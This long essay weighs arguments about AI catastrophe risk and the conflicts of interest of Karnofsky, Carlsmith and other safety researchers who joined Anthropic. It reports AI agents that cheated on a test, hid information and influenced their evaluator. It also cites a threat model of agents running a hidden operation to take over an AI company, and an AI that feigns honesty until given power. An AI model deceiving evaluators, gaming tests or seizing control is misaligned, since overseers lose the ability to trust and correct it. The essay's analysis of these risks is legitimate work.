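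In 2023 this was only a hope, so the experiment counts in Karnofsky's favour. However, it comes from researchers connected with Anthropic and, as its title indicates, covers failures that people already know how to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of ideas when a benchmark measures which ones worked. No benchmark can yet measure whether a very capable model has stopped being deceptive or has only become better at deceiving people, and pessimists think this is the problem that would kill everyone. Chen and colleagues have shown that automated research can do some of the work Karnofsky wants from it, though probably the easier part.

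The other uncertainty is time. Karnofsky's plan assumes that roughly human-level systems will have a few months for this work. CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, and expects that lead to last less than a month. The shorter lead might matter less than it seems, because a million copies of a model, each working at the speed of one person, would do about 83,000 person-years of research in a month. But people would still need time to check the results and decide which to trust, and running more copies would not give them more time.

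In the three years and nine months from GPT-4's release to December 2026, researchers were able to study real misbehaviour instead of theorising about it. Karnofsky was right that AI did not rush through the human range in a few weeks. But for most of that time the models could not do much alignment research on their own, so it does not show how long the more useful period, when they can, will last. Amodei's remark that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 suggests that this period could be short.

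### Why the same findings lead to different conclusions

Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found it much worse than she had expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within about six months. More capable models might then join the operation and weaken the company's security until they controlled its work. The agents in July were not trying very hard to deceive people. Future agents could hide better, so she is not sure there will be another warning this clear.

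Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives nearly the opposite reading. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental doom. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and think new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. They still take the danger seriously, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. According to a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic once wrote a letter to Congress saying that its own models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests rather than evidence of misaligned goals, but later withdrew it.

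Much of this disagreement depends on a distinction that Karnofsky took from Carlsmith, between an AI that is only misaligned and one that is misaligned and also seeks power. Karnofsky thinks current models are clearly only misaligned. They want, or act as if they want, some things that their makers did not intend, as most employees do. He suspects that Yudkowsky hardly distinguishes between the two, because Yudkowsky expects any sufficiently capable AI to pursue something ruthlessly. People who make the distinction see the attack as agents cheating on a test with alarming persistence, while those who don't see it as an example of how any sufficiently capable agent pursues a goal. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it, which could fit either view.

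How much such an event should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Suppose someone thinks survival is an even bet. If she thinks an attack like this is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, her estimate of survival should fall to 25%. If she thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless testing would produce it in either world, her estimate should fall to about 45%. A pessimist who starts at 2% should drop to 0.7% or 1.7%, and will hardly notice the difference. These figures are only illustrations, but an investigation into the cause would be very useful because it would narrow the disagreement about the ratio.

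Good behaviour is even harder to interpret than bad. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for a power-hungry AI might be to be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of everything. He admitted that this leaves people concerned about alignment in an almost impossible position, since they would have no bad behaviour to point to. So the absence of power-seeking is poor evidence about a very capable model, though it is fair evidence about a clumsy one.

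A pessimist who relies too much on this argument will treat misbehaviour as evidence that AI is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that it is cunning, so no result could ever count in favour of hope. Karnofsky recommends an experiment that offers a way out, in which researchers deliberately train a model to deceive and then test whether others can detect it. If the others repeatedly succeeded with models as capable as those in use, pessimists would have to take that seriously, and if they repeatedly failed, Karnofsky would find it hard to explain away.

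Mowshowitz describes the same split in his judgment of Anthropic. He thinks the company looks great to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look rather grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. The evidence up to December 2026 doesn't settle which is true, but it does rule out some of the confident claims on both sides. AI neither shot past human level as soon as it got there nor stayed as harmless as the language models of early 2023. Karnofsky's minimum of 10% is easily consistent with this evidence. His "probably" of 2025 looks shakier, because it rested partly on the fact that nobody had seen much ambition in AI systems, and people have now seen more.

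### Whether a true estimate can be irresponsible

Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In calling it self-fulfilling, he objects to the belief's effects, just as people who make the complacency charge object to the effects of optimism. If expecting doom can make it more likely, so can expecting to be fine. Moderates who use the first point against pessimists therefore cannot dismiss the second on principle, and pessimists who complain about complacency have to accept that despair may do harm too.

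A true estimate can in principle do harm. In the precaution model, a developer that estimated the danger accurately took more risk than one that overestimated it. Someone who knows she is addressing companies that want to win has a reason to be careful about what she tells them, or at least to include what she thinks they should do about it.

Withholding hopeful estimates also misleads the public. Suppose five researchers honestly put the chance of survival at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 75%, an average of 40%. If the two most hopeful say nothing for fear of causing complacency, the public hears an average of about 22%. Listeners who learn that hopeful people are holding back will adjust the figure upwards, but they won't know by how much, and they may stop believing the three who spoke. A few people keeping quiet once would do little damage, but a general rule of silence would make every published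 estimate less informative, including the alarming ones that the rule's supporters want people to believe.

So the case for withholding an honest estimate is weak when the audience is the public, which already hears many other estimates and, in the experiments so far, does not seem to become less worried after reading something hopeful. The case is stronger for a private briefing to an executive who is looking for a reason to go ahead. In situations between these two, instead of silence, critics can ask a person who says that things will probably turn out well to add that a 50% or even a 10% chance of disaster is far more than anyone should accept, and to say which precautions the estimate assumes. Karnofsky did most of this in the interview, where he called the risk much greater than people take in any other area and said that being irresponsible is different from being doomed. A headline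 or a colleague's summary can easily leave out his warning about the size of the risk.

He told podcast listeners that he had become more hopeful and described his reasons, but only the people he had sent his memo to could check the full argument. If he kept the memo private to avoid encouraging complacency, the precaution achieved little, because the public heard the hopeful conclusion anyway.

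## What it shows that proponents went to work at AI companies

Karnofsky was working at Anthropic when he gave the 2025 interview, and Carlsmith joined the company about four months later. Critics often treat these moves as evidence about the hopeful view. How right they are depends on when each man formed his opinions, what he stood to gain, and what other people with similar opinions did.

### Karnofsky's career and his family's stake

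Karnofsky had ties to AI companies long before he worked at one. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 while running Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI as part of the deal that gave him the seat. He has since said that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and that he doubts it was ever crucial. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that Karnofsky and Dario's sister Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. The Amodeis both worked at OpenAI until late 2020, when they left with several colleagues to found Anthropic.

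In early 2023 Karnofsky disclosed on his blog that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was about to take leave from Open Philanthropy to work on safety standards for AI developers, and a forum member asked how he would handle the conflict of interest. Karnofsky replied that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict. He thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice, without formal powers, or might decide he could not work on standards at all.

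"Success without dignity" appeared in March 2023, the month his leave began, and does not mention the equity in its text or footnotes. The omission matters less than it would in an article about Anthropic, because the argument is about whether AI will take over, not any company's merits. But a reader of its footnote about working for an AI lab would want to know about his stake. When he restated his view later that year, he put a disclosure at the top of the section that recommended supporting a "successful, careful AI lab".

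One reader asked how much of Anthropic Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law owned, and wrote that a family stake potentially worth billions would certainly affect the reader's own views. A moderator called the comment unnecessarily sarcastic and issued a warning. Karnofsky declined to give the amount, but he edited a post to state that the equity existed, which he had expected readers to assume. He did not deny that it might affect his views. He objected only to people inferring his opinion on specific questions from his marriage, which he said had led them to wrong conclusions more than once.

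Holden Karnofsky helped to develop responsible scaling policies in 2023 and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024. He wrote there about the principles behind such voluntary commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Anthropic hired him in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" reporting to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in February after he had updated his LinkedIn profile.

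Two years after wondering whether his conflict of interest barred him from working on safety standards, Karnofsky was helping to design Anthropic's own. This is less troubling than it looks, because people expect an employee to favour his employer, whereas a seemingly neutral adviser to the whole industry who was married to one company's president could have misled them. Karnofsky made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that much of what a non-profit offers is its neutrality and that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, "and rightly so".

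Wiblin put the family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was far smaller then than when it went public in November 2026, so the stake is probably worth much more now. If his wife keeps her pledge, the family will give away four-fifths of her shares. That reduces their personal gain from Anthropic's success, but they still have a reason to want it to succeed, because the size of the donation also depends on the share price.

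### Carlsmith's reasons for going

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he left to help write Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants the model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that this might be the best way for him to help, but that he is not confident it is.

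He raises the serious objection that most of the danger from misalignment probably comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't prevent. He answers that an obedient system could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions went wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and that the distinction between obeying and disobeying may be unclear. Instructions also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also wanted to see frontier development up close after years of writing about it from a distance, and to work with the people who would have to put alignment methods into practice.

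Very little of the post is hopeful. Carlsmith sees a double-digit percent chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the disaster or playing an important role in it. He says no developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem, which is close to what Karnofsky proposed in 2023. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out such a plan in detail, which made him more pessimistic. He agrees that luck and help from AI might be enough, but thinks humanity should try extremely hard not to stake everyone's lives on them.

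The license charge therefore doesn't fit him well, because he does not justify building dangerous AI by saying that things will probably turn out fine. He thinks the medical and economic benefits do not justify the present risk, and that the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. He supports capability restraint, his term for slowing or halting frontier development, ideally everywhere and with enforcement, until people understand far better how to make it safe. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He also thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

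Carlsmith joined anyway because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits in footnotes that this exercise is misleading if it ignores what Anthropic's staff would do elsewhere, and that he distrusts any hope that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial costs. He adds that taking the job could be right even if Anthropic does harm on the whole, as long as his own work helps. He also doesn't accept that everyone who wants restraint should stay outside AI companies, because a company can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

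One reader found it incredible that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" yet ended with him going there. The reader thought he was straining to justify a decision he knew to be wrong, and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. A sincere person and a skilful rationaliser could both have written the post, so it doesn't show which reader is right. But a rationaliser would have had less reason to include so many statements that others can hold him to. For example, Carlsmith promised that if he could not write in public as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

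### The argument over equity

Another reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a huge sum by deciding that it isn't.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. Some bias would remain, since an employee may also worry about losing a salary or annoying colleagues. But he was not willing to turn down so much money casually. His reasons included donations, as well as security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough to receive them, and to reconsider as he learned more or gained influence.

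He was also unsure what general rule would be best. If AI companies paid everybody in cash, no employee's wealth would depend on the share price. Or they could pay only their safety staff in cash, at the same total value. But if people expected safety researchers to refuse shares and get nothing in return, those who cared about money as well as safety would have a reason to work on capabilities instead.

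An Anthropic employee who holds shares said he did not notice them affecting his judgment when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. A reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought his friends, his secure and prestigious job and the feeling of being an insider put much more pressure on his beliefs than the shares did. If he is right, refusing equity removes only a small part of the bias. One participant concluded that staff should refuse equity anyway, and should also have an explicit plan for resisting the influence of the people around them.

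Money that people intend to give away can also bias them. According to another employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations of shares three to one, up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, up to a quarter. So if an early employee donates $1 million in shares, charities receive $4 million. Even someone with no interest in luxury has a strong reason to want the company to do well if they care a great deal about malaria or animal welfare. Carlsmith suggested that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, should on balance be glad that some Anthropic staff kept their shares. He said this depended on how much those staff gave and to whom.

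### How much less their word should count

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that concern about his interests was "totally legitimate", and that people should think about the incentives of anyone who speaks from inside a company and should not simply trust him. He said he had never cared about money, but did not expect people to believe it. He said that ideology and personal history also distort opinions, so he tries to work out what agenda each speaker has. Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information needed to judge a company's decisions. Karnofsky agreed, and said some questions are very hard to have a view on.

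Critics could conclude from the moves to Anthropic that the hopeful view is false, that its supporters' word should count for less, that the view leads people to AI companies, or that the public has lost some independent critics.

The moves don't show that the view is false, since a person who was right about the odds could have taken the same job.

A supporter's interests do affect how much a listener should learn from his opinion alone. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A disinterested expert would endorse it with a probability of 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. An expert who would benefit from people believing it would endorse it with a probability of 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. The table shows the probability the listener should give the claim after each expert endorses it. The numbers are illustrative.

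| Expert | Endorses if true | Endorses if false | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after a refusal to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Interested | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The interested expert's endorsement is still some evidence, but not much. Three such endorsements, even from people who reached their opinions independently, would raise the listener's belief only to 77%, less than a single endorsement from a disinterested expert would. Colleagues who see each other every day do not form their opinions independently, so the true figure would be lower.

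In this example, the interested expert's refusal to endorse the claim is just as informative as the other expert's, because the interested expert had a reason to say yes. By the same logic, Karnofsky's estimate of roughly even odds that things go well deserves a discount, while Carlsmith's statement that Anthropic has no adequate plan deserves little or none. However, participants in the equity discussion pointed out that many people believe AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and these people will discount the warnings too. Inside a company, a shareholder's warning may carry more weight, because colleagues know that he would lose money along with them.

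The discount applies only to opinions that listeners have to take on trust, not to arguments they can check for themselves.

Karnofsky reached his view well before he took the job, but his family already had a stake when he reached it. His readers in March 2023 should already have treated him as an interested expert, and joining Anthropic two years later added a salary and colleagues to a much larger interest. Carlsmith is a better test of whether the view came before any incentive to hold it. He published his 5% estimate while he worked for a grantmaker, and by the time he joined Anthropic his figure was in double digits. The two figures may not answer exactly the same question, but his estimate appears to have risen, whereas a wish to work there would predict a fall. He did have some financial interest, since he already owned shares in public companies that gain from AI.

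### Losing critics from outside

When experts join a company that benefits from a claim, their endorsements of it can become weaker evidence for the public, even if none of them changes his mind. In the example above, endorsements from two independent, disinterested experts would raise the listener's belief to 94%. If both had joined such a company, the same endorsements would raise it only to 69%, because the listener cannot see whether the job has affected their judgment and has to allow for the possibility. Working there may also make their opinions better informed, but the listener cannot easily check that either.

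Carlsmith acknowledges the objection that his move to Anthropic adds to a concentration of talent. The company already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI safety, which could lead to groupthink and make them less willing to criticise it. It also means that if Anthropic goes wrong, many of those people will be contributing to the mistake. He calls this a real concern and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". Karnofsky would accept even more concentration among those who choose to work for an AI company. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that eight or nine out of ten talented, safety-minded employees should go to the company they consider most responsible, partly because otherwise a company would gain no recruiting advantage from being responsible. He did not think everyone concerned about safety should work at Anthropic, and praised several outside groups.

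Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to write before he accepted the job. He needs Anthropic's approval for anything specifically about his work there, but can otherwise write whatever he likes about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff informally what he is planning. He showed them the departure post before publishing it, and the published version still includes his statement that Anthropic may help to destroy humanity. He acknowledges that informal and social pressure could also restrict or distort what he says. He also thinks it was bad that Anthropic used to have secret agreements forbidding former employees to disparage it, a practice the company has since given up.

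Karnofsky had much less independence to lose when he joined Anthropic in 2025, since he had probably stopped being an outside watchdog about eight years earlier. Before joining, he said that confidentiality duties limited what he could tell people about OpenAI, because he had served on its board and was married to a former employee. He said he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, but he also thought that careless public talk about important organisations was generally unproductive because it tended to cause drama and waste people's energy.

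Employees of AI companies can still disagree in public, but it isn't clear how much this achieves. A reader of Carlsmith's post observed that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views on the danger of AI and the need for restraint, yet the company's lobbying doesn't appear to reflect them. The reader thought staff could change this by asking the policy team for more information and arguing with it. If they tried and failed, outsiders would have reason to doubt how much influence safety-minded employees have.

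### Who ends up speaking for each view

A company's staff may be hopeful even if working there has changed nobody's mind. In a hypothetical group of a hundred safety researchers, half think careful work at a frontier developer reduces the risk and half think it does harm. Forty of the believers and ten of the doubters join such a company. Its safety staff is then 80% believers, while the researchers outside are 80% doubters. If five of the doubters on staff later resign, the share of believers there rises to 89%. These percentages reflect who chose to join and stay, so they aren't evidence of whether the work reduces the risk.

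Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he said that the moderates around Open Philanthropy were selected for their views. But if moderate views reliably led people to AI companies, Carlsmith's former colleagues should have gone there too. Carlsmith credits much of Open Philanthropy's research on AI to himself, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and of the four, only he joined a frontier developer. Davidson left in early 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, and Finnveden went to Redwood Research that summer. Cotra is now at METR, where she investigated the attack on Hugging Face and became more alarmed.

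Karnofsky wrote that his 2023 argument relied heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. Christiano had worked at OpenAI years earlier, but in 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. These few people are not a representative sample, and Redwood and METR both work closely with AI companies. Still, their careers suggest that people with a moderate view can accept a job at a frontier developer, but that the view does little to push them into one. Karnofsky's own move shows even less about where the view leads, because he is married to the president of an AI company.

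Pessimists have interests too. MIRI relies on donors, and Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If AI proved fairly easy to control, much of their life's work would look mistaken. A listener who expects Yudkowsky to warn of doom whatever the evidence should learn little from another warning. One participant in the equity discussion said that like-minded friends influence pessimists as well, but thought it fair to hold people to a higher standard when their employer's product might destroy the world. Pessimists at non-profits also have much less money at stake, since no non-profit can offer anything like a founder's shares.

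Employees who resign in alarm have usually given something up. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly announced that he was leaving. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

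Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, because people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. He also gained a large audience, since his announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, though he could hardly have counted on that. His resignation also shows that some people become more worried while working at frontier developers, so the job doesn't always make people complacent.

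OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. If the summary is accurate, this reaction from inside the company may be just as informative, because the alignment lead had strong reasons to reassure the public and did not.

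### What would count as acting against interest

Outsiders can learn most from acts that a biased person would rarely perform. Suppose, again for illustration, that 20% of employees with sound judgment would refuse equity, but only 2% of those swayed by the money would. An outsider who started at even odds should then be 91% confident that an employee who refused has sound judgment. Accepting equity is much weaker evidence, because most people in both groups would accept it. It raises the probability that money has swayed the employee only from 50% to 55%. So critics can reasonably say that Carlsmith missed a chance to reassure them, but they cannot infer much about his judgment from his decision to take the shares.

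Supporting rules that would hurt one's own company is another possible test, though stating support is easier than giving up money. In late 2023, after disclosing his family's interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, possibly lasting decades, on improving general AI capabilities and producing the most useful chips. He also considered a more realistic measure, a US law against training runs larger than those of the time until developers had a convincing scientific way to limit the danger. He thought the law would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, but he had very little confidence in that opinion.

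Such a law would have hurt both companies in which his wife owned shares, so the statement counts in his favour. It would count for more if he had campaigned for the law. He said he was undecided about whether to prioritise advocating any particular policy, and he put his effort into voluntary policies that companies were more likely to accept.

Carlsmith faced a similar test when a reader asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith said that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and that he might still sign. His hesitation fits his habit, as a philosopher, of spelling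 out what he means. An employee who wanted to avoid trouble might give the same answer, but his colleagues' signatures show that people working at Anthropic could sign.

A promise to leave under certain conditions is useful if outsiders can tell when those conditions arise. Karnofsky said in the interview that he would not want to be part of a company that had an AI capable of unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it was malign. If the signs were uncertain, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, which gives him a lot of discretion. Carlsmith's conditions are less dramatic, but outsiders could more easily notice if he stopped writing about the dangers of AI.

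Caution by the company is harder to interpret than a financial sacrifice by an employee, since Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced a delay in November 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing should eventually make such sacrifices easier by giving staff a public market for their shares. If Carlsmith gave away his shares before a difficult decision about releasing a model, outsiders would have better reason to trust his advice than another essay could give them.
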